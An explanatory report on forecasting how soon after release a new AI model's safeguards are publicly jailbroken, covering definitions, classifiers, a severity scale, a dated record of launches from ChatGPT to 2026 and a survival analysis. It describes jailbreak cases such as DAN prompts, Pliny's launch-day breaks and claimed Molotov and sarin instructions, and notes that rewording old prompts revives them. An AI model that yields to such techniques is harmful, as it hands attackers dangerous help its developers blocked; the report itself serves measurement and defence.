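# Forecasting how soon the public breaks a new AI model's safeguards

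## What counts as the first public jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, including those for bomb-making instructions. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a jailbreak as extra content wrapped around a forbidden request so that the system answers anyway. "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a well-known early example, dates from the launch of ChatGPT and could be attached to almost any question.

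The time to first public jailbreak is the time from a model's general release to the first publicly reported jailbreak that meets a stated severity threshold, which is the least serious break a forecaster will count. With a good forecast, a developer would know how soon after launch its response team has to be ready, and a government could judge how long the model's safeguards are likely to keep a dangerous ability away from attackers.

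To forecast the time to the first public jailbreak, a forecaster has to decide when to start counting, what output qualifies, who must confirm the break and how much of it must be public. Depending on these choices, the time for the same launch can be zero hours or a few days, or there may be no qualifying jailbreak.

### How safeguards try to stop a jailbreak

Safeguards are all the measures meant to keep users from getting harmful output. Refusal training changes the model itself. According to *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of national-security and public-safety risks, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's judgements of its answers, or a version that uses an AI's judgements instead. The model learns to recognise malicious messages and either refuse or harmlessly explain why the request is a problem.

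A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. These small AI systems check each exchange as it happens. When one detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, it stops the model from responding. The user gets a notice, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead.

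Monitoring means reviewing past use for patterns of misuse, so it can shorten how long a jailbreak stays useful but cannot prevent its first success. In an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic also listed access controls, threat intelligence, rapid response and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting breaks.

Any of these layers can fail. Refusal-trained models and classifiers both learn from examples to tell acceptable requests from forbidden ones, and CNAS points out that no model generalizes perfectly from its training data. In a statement about access to Fable 5, Anthropic said it suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

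### When the clock starts

A developer may announce a model before outsiders can use it, give early access to selected partners, release it to everyone, and later withdraw and redeploy it. Forecasters could start counting the hours from any of these moments.

General release is a more useful starting point than announcement or early access, because from then on anyone with an account can try to break the model. Starting at the announcement adds days when the public has no model to attack. With early access, testers may break a model before the public sees it. CNAS notes that Fable 5's model card, the technical document that accompanies a model, reported a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had built. If that report counted, the time to first public jailbreak would be zero, because the report came out with the model.

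Redeployment makes the time to a first jailbreak harder to measure. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access on 12 June after a US export-control order, and restored it on 1 July. If someone had posted a serious break on 3 July, it would have come 24 days after general release, two days after redeployment, and after about five days of public access. The 24-day figure also spans two versions of the product, because Anthropic restored access with an improved classifier that blocks the technique behind the suspension in over 99% of cases.

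A cleaner rule is to stop the first clock when access ends and start a new one if the model returns with changed safeguards. Smaller changes still complicate the timing. Anthropic warned in a follow-up post in early July that its classifiers might change in response to feedback, so attackers face the model plus whatever safeguards are running that day.

### What output counts

A tester first needs to know what the model refuses under ordinary conditions, or they may credit a jailbreak for an answer that anyone could have gotten by asking directly. MLCommons, an industry consortium, establishes this baseline for text models in its jailbreak benchmark with 1,200 prompts across twelve risk categories, worded as a non-adversarial user would word them.

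The model's answer also needs a grade. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) covers red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. It recommends that testers agree on what counts as a violation before they begin, and that they score the user's request separately from the model's response. A plainly criminal request is a less serious finding if the model gives a vague or broken answer than if it gives working code.

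Deciding what counts as a jailbreak is difficult in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers use many of the same skills. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups. Prohibited uses include ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing (trial break-ins that check a system's defences) and writing exploits, which are code that turns a software flaw into an attack. The classifiers are meant to block both of these groups. Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tends to be defensive, and benign use includes debugging and patching.

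Anthropic nonetheless blocks a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones, on purpose. It calls this band the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so more legitimate users meet a refusal and fewer dangerous requests slip past. The company's 2026 distinction between kinds of jailbreak depends on how far past this margin a break reaches:

- A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but only into the safety margin or sometimes into ambiguous territory. The model does something the classifiers would normally have blocked, and it is very unlikely to be harmful.
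- A narrow harmful jailbreak draws out a specific behaviour that the developer really does want to stop. Anthropic puts these at low to moderate severity, because an attacker can do little else with them.
- A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, but as of 30 June it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The "first jailbreak" could therefore come within hours of release if minor ones count, or months later or never if only universal ones count.

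"Universal" has more than one meaning. Anthropic uses it for a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. CNAS uses it for a technique that works across many requests, potentially in unrelated domains, as DAN did with hacking, weapons and sexual content. A method that unblocked all of cybersecurity but nothing in biology would meet Anthropic's description and reach only the middle level of CNAS's proposed scale of universality. The narrower meaning, which requires a method to work on most harmful requests within one domain, is easier to test.

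Tricks that get Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, do not count as jailbreaks. Anthropic does not try to prevent them, and it publishes those instructions itself.

A jailbreak can also succeed by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Researchers therefore use two measures: the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single response to a fixed query shows the unwanted behaviour, and ASR@N, which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. A technique that works once in a thousand attempts can still produce a convincing screenshot, so the definition has to specify how reliably a technique must work.

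### Who confirms it, and how public it has to be

People who claim a jailbreak have reason to exaggerate it, and developers have reason to play it down. In June 2026, a security researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic replied within days that the demonstration had not bypassed its classifiers (Daily Security Review, *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*). Outsiders struggle to judge such disputes because they can't tell from a screenshot whether a classifier failed or correctly let a harmless answer through.

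Letting developers decide what counts as a jailbreak has worked poorly, at least by testers' account. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, the non-profit he leads, which tests models for many developers before release. He reports that the companies listen but dispute severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act on a finding. Like the developers, Gleave has an interest in the matter, because his organisation does outside testing.

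Still, an outside tester can run the same test on every company's models more easily than a single developer can. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tried the same attacks on four models. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. CNAS proposes giving the job to the US government, which would have a standing process to reproduce each reported attack, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. Because either route takes time, the sensible convention is to date a jailbreak by its publication, even though confirmation comes later.

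"Public" can mean that someone has claimed a jailbreak, demonstrated it, or published the technique. Claims are easy to make, and some are false. A demonstration, such as a transcript or a video, is better evidence, though its maker can edit it or show only the one attempt that worked. Other people can test a published technique, but a careful researcher may withhold a technique because it is dangerous, so counting only published techniques will miss some of the worst breaks or date them late.

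Criminals also have reasons to keep jailbreaks secret. Mascellino (2026) reported in July, in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A jailbreak can be used or sold without anyone posting it openly, so the date of the first public jailbreak is at best an upper bound on when attackers first succeeded.

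### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software security has a common standard for rating the severity of flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In June 2026, Anthropic argued that AI needed an equivalent for jailbreaks, because developers had no agreed way to decide which ones to fix first and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. In an early July post, Anthropic published a first draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

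The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends the steps to be exponential, so that each level is several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
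| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public |

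Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills, though they can look alike. Capability gain depends on how useful the output is to someone who knows hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the user must know about working with language models.

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous the technique. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores to get an initial level. Assessors may raise that level, for example when the developer has no near-term fix or when the model has found a grave new flaw in widely deployed software, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack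 of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Two of these rules matter to a forecaster. First, publication raises a technique's score, because a secret technique can score zero for discoverability but gets full marks once someone posts it. Published techniques therefore all score the same on that axis, and only the other three axes distinguish them. Second, the initial score is a floor, so if the question is whether a break reached at least CJS-2, an initial score of CJS-2 settles it without waiting for a discretionary review.

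The harder problem is the baseline for capability gain. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model found the flaw that month, when (Anthropic assumes) no other tool or model could, the gain to an attacker would be large and the jailbreak would rate as severe. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

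This is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it complicates forecasting because the baseline changes whenever other tools improve. The baseline hardly shifts in the first week after a launch but shifts a great deal over several years of launches, so a longer time to the first CJS-2 break might reflect stronger safeguards or merely stronger competitors. Also, if a model can do nothing beyond what its rivals can do, no cyber jailbreak of it will be rated above CJS-0 without a discretionary upgrade, even if its safeguards fail within minutes.

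The baseline also depends on how well other developers guard their models. Oathout and colleagues put 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to a range of models. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. A jailbreak of a closed model adds nothing if a capable open model already provides the same help. The remedy is to fix the baseline at the tools available on the day of release, so that later models don't change it.

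There is also no agreed scale for severity. In June 2026, CNAS proposed four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth, which has no equivalent in the CJS draft, records whether a jailbreak lasts for only a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an extended task in which the model acts on its own. The other three roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Any question that relies on a severity level should name the scale and the version.

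### A question that a forecaster could settle

For cybersecurity, a workable question under the July 2026 draft would be:

> How many hours pass between a model's general release and the first publication of a technique that gets the model to perform a cyber task its developer says it blocks, at an initial severity of CJS-1 or higher?

A jailbreak is published when someone posts enough detail for a stranger to repeat the technique, and its date is the time of that post. A tester with no tie to the claimant or the developer must reproduce the result within 30 days, in at least one of ten attempts, and score it against the tools available on release day. If 90 days pass with no such post, or the developer withdraws the model first, the case is censored, meaning that no jailbreak had been seen when observation stopped and only a lower bound on its time is known.

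A weaker variant measures the hours until anyone posts a transcript, screenshot or recording of the model doing something it refuses when asked plainly. Minor jailbreaks in any domain count, and nobody has to confirm them. This version works for launches that predate the CJS scale, but it lets in some fakes and flukes.

The stronger variant counts only a universal jailbreak. The outside tester must find that one published technique works on most of a fixed set of refused requests across a whole domain, and for cybersecurity the initial score must be CJS-3 or higher. Many launches would probably end as censored observations. Fable 5 would have been censored when Anthropic suspended it on 12 June, giving a lower bound of only three days of public access on the time to a universal jailbreak.

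## The dated record of launches, 2022 to 2026

For most launches since 2022, the only evidence of a first break is a social media post, a company announcement or a news story about either. Nobody graded the output on a fixed scale, and usually no outside tester reproduced it. Such evidence can support a rough answer to the weaker question of how many hours passed before somebody showed the model doing something it normally refuses to do.

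### ChatGPT and "Do Anything Now"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by December its users were sharing DAN prompts. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this sharing. They gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-collection websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks. The researchers identified the jailbreaks mostly from users' own tags, then had three people independently label a sample of 400 prompts, and the three agreed almost perfectly.

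Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days and produced an average of nine each. The researchers also sorted the prompts into 131 "communities", meaning clusters of related prompts rather than groups of people.

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on six models, using 107,250 samples that covered 13 kinds of forbidden request. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time, because OpenAI kept changing the model. After an update on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But when the researchers reworded a tenth of the text in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

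The same five prompts worked on two successive models, so someone who attacks a new model on launch day can start with everything that worked on the last one, and may need to change only some words. A developer can try the old prompts first, as OpenAI now does. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes testing the model before release against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

Shen and colleagues write that jailbreaks had spread "since ChatGPT's release day", but the prompts they collected begin in December, so the study contains no example from the day itself. Users probably published the first ChatGPT jailbreak within hours of the release. If only DAN counts, it took between a day and a month.

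For GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, the study gives only an upper bound on the time to a break, because the model's safeguards had already been broken when the researchers finished testing it. Statisticians call this left-censoring, the reverse of the censoring in the last section, where the safeguards still held when observation stopped. The bound is too loose to show whether GPT-4's safeguards were broken in its first week.

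### Launch-day breaks in 2024 and 2025

The GPT-4o launch has the best timestamps in this record. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, OpenAI presented the model at around 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024. About four hours later, at 2:29 pm, a pseudonymous user known as Pliny the Prompter or Pliny the Liberator posted a jailbreak on X. The post included the entire prompt, which anyone could paste into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. VentureBeat's examples of the resulting output are explicit song lyrics and attempts to diagnose patients from X-ray images. OpenAI had forbidden both, but neither would be much use to someone planning serious harm.

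Pliny told VentureBeat that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. He said that when people reported a prompt had stopped working, a few retries or small wording changes revived it. Although this is a boast, it agrees with what Shen and colleagues measured. He named GPT-4o among the easiest models to break. He said the hardest were those that accepted only limited kinds of input, such as voice, or had strict filters that wiped the whole conversation.

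On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019. Pliny got past their safeguards within hours, as Gülen (2025) reported in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*. An open-weight launch is an odd case for this record because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing, so a jailbreak prompt gives a determined attacker little that he could not get another way. OpenAI had anticipated this and tested how dangerous gpt-oss-120b became after hostile retraining in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also can't recall or patch downloaded copies. The hours until Pliny's post measure only refusal training, since there were no classifiers or monitoring behind it.

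GPT-5 followed on 7 August. An OpenAI spokesperson said that testers had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. At least three groups claimed to have broken it within a day. NeuralTrust said it got instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages, and Tenable said it got a recipe in four. SPLX instead reported scores from more than 1,000 attack scenarios. GPT-5 scored 13.6% for safety with no safety instructions and 57.1% with a basic set. All three companies sell security products or services, so breaking a famous model quickly was good publicity for them.

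The public broke GPT-5's safeguards in less than a day despite 5,000 hours of testing, partly because there were so many potential attackers. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a post in which an OpenAI employee put the model's launch audience at 700 million people. If one in 140,000 of them spent an hour trying to break the model, the public would match those 5,000 hours on the first day. OpenAI also gave a larger figure of more than 9,000 hours by over 400 outside testers across all its red-teaming campaigns. Mowshowitz calculated that this came to 22.5 hours each, and would have liked more.

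The testers had also not promised anything better. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks with versions of GPT-5 before release. It concluded, in a passage Mowshowitz reproduces, that tailored attacks over several messages "may occasionally succeed" with a lot of effort, and would mostly produce harms of moderate severity that existing models could already cause. The Molotov recipes fit that description, except that they took less effort to get.

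### The launches of 2026

Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* dates the model's release to 6 February 2026. AIM Intelligence, a safety company in Seoul, began testing immediately and said it needed 30 minutes to get detailed instructions for making sarin gas and smallpox virus. It announced this five days after the release. A forecaster who confuses the time needed to break the safeguards with the time until the announcement will be off by a factor of 240. Under the convention of dating a jailbreak by its publication, the time to jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.6 is five days.

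If the claim is accurate, this is the most serious break in the record, but the evidence is thin. Intelligibberish is a secondary source, and Anthropic had not publicly responded at the time of writing. Intelligibberish also cites no outside expert who checked whether the instructions would work. Only a specialist could tell, because a model can produce a detailed, confident-sounding recipe that is useless.

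Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was available for three days, during which nobody established an undisputed break. For OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it is unclear which date to count from. On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI opened it and its smaller variants only to a few trusted partners, with general availability to follow "in the coming weeks" (Willison, 2026). OpenAI published the full system card, its technical account of the model, on 9 July. By then the UK AI Security Institute had found attacks that worked, but Penligent, a security vendor, points out that the public evidence does not show an ordinary ChatGPT user repeating them.

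Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI described Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also withheld the model's most advanced cyberattack abilities from the public, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post. Jailbreaking the public version may therefore not unlock everything the full model can do.

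A researcher nonetheless claimed to have broken Astra within 24 hours, according to AGI Agent's *LLM Daily* (2026), a newsletter that links to a LinkedIn post and a Reddit discussion. The claim is consistent with OpenAI's test results, because a model can resist most attempts and still be broken on launch day if one public attempt succeeds. The newsletter does not describe what Astra produced, so there is no way to grade the break.

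It is also unclear which date to count as Astra's release. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that on 3 September OpenAI was giving the model to "a limited set of organizations", with paying users to follow over the coming days. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, expected the rollout to take about a week. If general release means the day when every paying customer had access, the researcher may have broken Astra's safeguards before that day.

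OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the launch after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Without a launch, we can't measure how long the public would have taken to break its safeguards. If developers start to hold back the models that are easiest to break, the average time to break the models they do release will grow, although the failures Stanciuc reports were not specifically about jailbreaks.

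Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the most recent launch in the table. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's safety approach on 13 October. A news search found no dated public break of its safeguards.

### Eleven launches compared

The severity column reflects the reported output. "Low" means material that a developer restricts but that is easy to find elsewhere, and "high" means detailed help with weapons that could kill many people. "Ungraded" means the report doesn't describe the output well enough to judge.

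| Launch | Release | First public break | Elapsed time | Claimant | Severity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 Nov 2022 | Release day; DAN in December | Under a day, loosely | Reddit and Discord users | Ungraded | Shen and colleagues, in passing |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | Undated | Upper bound only | Unknown | Ungraded | Shen and colleagues, from later tests |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 4 hours | Pliny | Low | VentureBeat; clock times and a public prompt |
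| gpt-oss (open-weight) | 5 Aug 2025 | Launch day | Hours | Pliny | Ungraded | Gülen; wrong release date |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 7 or 8 Aug 2025 | Under 24 hours | NeuralTrust, Tenable, SPLX | Low | SC Media; claimants' own accounts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 Feb 2026 | About 11 Feb 2026 | 5 days (30 minutes of work) | AIM Intelligence | High, if accurate | Intelligibberish; weak secondary source |
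| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Disputed | Censored at 3 days | A security researcher | Disputed | Trade press and Anthropic's denial |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (preview); system card 9 July | None dated | Censored | None | None | Willison and Penligent, for the dates |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sept 2026 | None dated | Censored | None | None | Personal blog, for the release date |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept 2026, in stages | 3 or 4 Sept 2026 | Under 24 hours | An unnamed researcher | Ungraded | AGI Agent; rests on social media posts |
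| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | None dated | Censored | None | None | Dragan and Popa, for the date |

Someone may have broken a model marked "None dated" without any journalist noticing, so the label does not show that the safeguards held. None of those three rows is based on systematic monitoring. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also date from the autumn of 2026, but without a dated break or documented monitoring, they would only add more uninformative entries.

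### What is wrong with the record

The table's most damaging fault is selection bias. A model whose safeguards are broken on the first day is more likely to make headlines than one whose safeguards last three weeks. The launches from 2022 to 2025 are in the table largely because somebody wrote about their failure, while those from mid-2026 are there because they were major launches, regardless of what happened afterwards.

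This difference creates an apparent trend that may not be real. All four dated launches up to the end of 2025 fell within about a day, but only one of the six in 2026 did. The sampling rule changed between the two groups. If all ten launches had come from a single fair sample, a split that lopsided would arise by chance only about 5% of the time, which would suggest progress. A fair comparison would need every major launch of 2023 to 2025, including the quiet ones. Some of the missing launches did have breaks. VentureBeat mentions that Pliny had jailbroken models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft by May 2024, but doesn't date the breaks.

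Two of the five launch-day breaks are Pliny's, and he is the only named individual with more than one. He told VentureBeat that being forbidden to do something makes him obsessively persistent. For launches where his break sets the recorded time, that time partly reflects how much free time he has and which models interest him. If he retired, the recorded times could lengthen without any improvement in the safeguards.

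Hardly anyone checks claims of launch-day breaks. The claim about GPT-4o has the best support, because Pliny's prompt was public and VentureBeat reported that it worked for anyone who pasted it in. For GPT-5, SC Media reported the accounts of the companies that said they had broken it, and a general statement from OpenAI about its efforts to improve safeguards. No outside tester scored any of the launch-day breaks against the tools available at the time, which a severity rating requires.

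The dates are also unreliable. Gülen gives 7 August as the release date of the open-weight models, which is two days late. A forecaster who took the release date from his article and the date of the break from Pliny's post would calculate that the break came before the release. VentureBeat's profile of Pliny also has inconsistent dates. It says that he founded a Discord community for jailbreakers in May 2023, but he told the interviewer, in or after May 2024, that he had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier. Neither slip matters much by itself, but most of the intervals in this record are shorter than a day, so a two-day error is larger than most of them.

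Selective reporting and unchecked claims make safeguards look weaker than they are, while jailbreaks that are kept private, or that researchers announce late, make them look stronger.

### The share broken within a day and within a week

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, and it can include launches where the event has not yet happened. Let T be the time from a model's launch to its first public jailbreak. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is longer than t, meaning that nobody has publicly jailbroken the model by time t. The share of launches broken by then is 1 − S(t).

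Some launches are censored, meaning that observation ended before a full week had passed and before any break occurred. Fable 5 was available for only three days, so forecasters can't count it as having survived a week, but leaving it out would discard three days of evidence. They usually handle such launches with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Each time a break occurs, they calculate the fraction of launches still under observation that survived that moment, then multiply the week's fractions together to estimate the share of launches that survive the week.

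GPT-4 has no usable date, which leaves ten launches. Suppose for now that silence counts as survival.

1. On the first day, ten launches are under observation and five break: ChatGPT, GPT-4o, gpt-oss, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. So S(1 day) = 5/10 = 0.5.
2. On day three, Fable 5 leaves the sample. S does not change.
3. On day five, four launches remain and one breaks, Opus 4.6. So S(5 days) = 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375.
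4. No other launch breaks before day seven, so S(7 days) is also 0.375.

The public breaks the safeguards of an estimated 50% of new models within 24 hours of launch and about 63% within a week. These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only ten launches. The 95% interval is 19% to 81% for the first day (exact binomial method) and 31% to 94% for the week (Greenwood's formula, the standard approximation for Kaplan–Meier estimates).

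Counting a launch as unbroken because nobody reported a break is generous. If GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon are excluded because nobody watched them closely, five of the remaining seven launches (71%) broke within a day. The weekly figure becomes 100%, since Opus 4.6 is then the only launch left on day five and it breaks. The 100% means only that every launch with a known outcome broke, which selective reporting would produce anyway.

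Other judgement calls matter less. Dating the Opus 4.6 break by AIM Intelligence's half hour of work, instead of by its announcement, raises the first-day share from 50% to 60%. Rejecting the Astra claim because a newsletter's link to LinkedIn is too weak a source lowers the share to 40%. Rejecting the ChatGPT date as too vague would lower it by about the same amount.

A bigger concern for a forecaster is that the results differ by developer. Five of the six OpenAI launches had a first-day break, while none of the four launches by Anthropic and Google has a break dated to the first day. The 50% average therefore describes neither group well. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's safeguards are worse, because OpenAI has the most famous chatbot and probably attracts the most attackers. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a small sample,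 gives a first-day probability of 75% for the next OpenAI launch and about 17% for one by Anthropic or Google. The 17% figure is unreliable because two of the four launches behind it have no dated break on record, and another is Opus 4.6, which AIM Intelligence says it broke in half an hour.

The true uncertainty is also further understated because the intervals above wrongly treat launches as independent. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss, and the same attackers were waiting for both. Ten launches therefore provide less information than ten independent trials would.

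### When only serious breaks count

Most of these breaks would matter little to a government. Explicit lyrics and Molotov recipes show that a safeguard failed, but they give an attacker nothing new. If the severity threshold is raised to detailed help with mass-casualty weapons, Opus 4.6 is the only launch that qualifies, and only if AIM Intelligence's account is right.

The calculation changes slightly for serious breaks, because a launch stays under observation after a trivial jailbreak. GPT-4o and GPT-5 therefore remain in the sample after the jailbreaks by Pliny and the security companies. None of the ten launches suffered a serious break within 24 hours. By day five, Fable 5 had left the sample and one of the other nine (11%) had suffered a serious break.

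The remaining breaks, of ChatGPT, gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra, are ungraded, and it is unclear from the reports whether they were serious. If all three were, the first-day share would be 30% and the weekly share 42%.

| What counts as a break | Within 24 hours (95% interval) | Within a week (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported break; silence counts as survival | 50% (19–81%) | 63% (31–94%) |
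| Any reported break; silent launches left out | 71% (29–96%) | 100% (too few cases for an interval) |
| Serious breaks only; ungraded ones treated as minor | 0% (0–31%) | 11% (under 1–48%) |
| Serious breaks only; ungraded ones treated as serious | 30% (7–65%) | 42% (10–73%) |

Changing the severity threshold can lower the first-week estimate from 63% to between 11% and 42%, so a forecast that doesn't state its threshold is close to meaningless. The 11% rests on a single claim from a weak source, and without that claim the record contains no confirmed serious break in the first week after any launch. Serious breaks may have gone unreported, because careful researchers and criminals both have reason to keep them quiet.

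No launch in the table has a break that meets the conditions of the stricter cybersecurity question from the last section. Every launch would be censored or unusable for that question, so the record can't provide a base rate for it.

### What a prediction market adds

People have bet at least once on how soon a new model's safeguards would be broken. Before GPT-5 came out or soon afterwards, users of Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, bet on whether Pliny would jailbreak the model on launch day. Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that it "took several hours for people to respond with 'obviously yes.'" He added that during those hours he had not considered that Pliny might be finding it hard.

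The remark suggests that Pliny needed several hours to break GPT-5's safeguards, about as long as he had needed for GPT-4o fifteen months earlier. "Obviously yes" also implies that an informed observer put the probability close to 100%. The record up to then supported a high probability, since the safeguards in all three of the dated OpenAI launches before GPT-5 had been broken within about a day. But three cases, picked partly because their safeguards were broken, could not justify near-certainty, especially that one particular person would do it before midnight.

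One of Mowshowitz's readers took the episode as proof that such markets are broken, complaining that traders wait until they can see who has won, then buy the winning side and take credit for foresight. The reader wanted a scoring system that rewards people who commit early. Markets already do this to some extent, since someone who buys "yes" at 50 cents and wins makes 50 cents, while someone who waits until the price is 98 cents makes two. The complaint is fairer as a criticism of how people read the price afterwards. A price of 98% two hours after Pliny has posted reflects news that traders have already seen. Judging whether they could forecast the result requires the price at release or earlier, which Mowshowitz's remark doesn't give.

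The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Launch day" is shorter than 24 hours. A model released at 10:30 in the morning, as GPT-4o was, leaves an attacker thirteen and a half hours until midnight, so a break the next morning would count in the table above, but a bet on "yes" would lose. Naming Pliny makes the market easy to settle, because traders only need to watch one account on X, but it also means the correct answer is "no" if he is ill that day and someone else breaks the model in an hour.

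A named attacker can also influence the result. Pliny could bet "yes" before posting a jailbreak, or bet "no" and hold a working one back until the next day. The temptation is small with play money, but with real money he would profit from choosing the date that the market was meant to predict.

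## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: one launch, several possible dates

Claude Fable 5 has the fullest public record of any launch so far, but people still disagree about whether anyone jailbroke it in its first three days. Pliny said he had. Researchers at Amazon reported a separate bypass, and the US government acted on it. Anthropic maintains that neither was a serious break. A forecaster who has all the facts right could date the first public jailbreak to 10 June, 12 June or 16 June, or record none.

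### What testers found before release

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Someone who fully broke Fable 5's cyber safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5.

In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic said Fable 5 resisted better than the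 company's earlier public models on these mostly simple tasks. The company also said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute got further than the bounty participants, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

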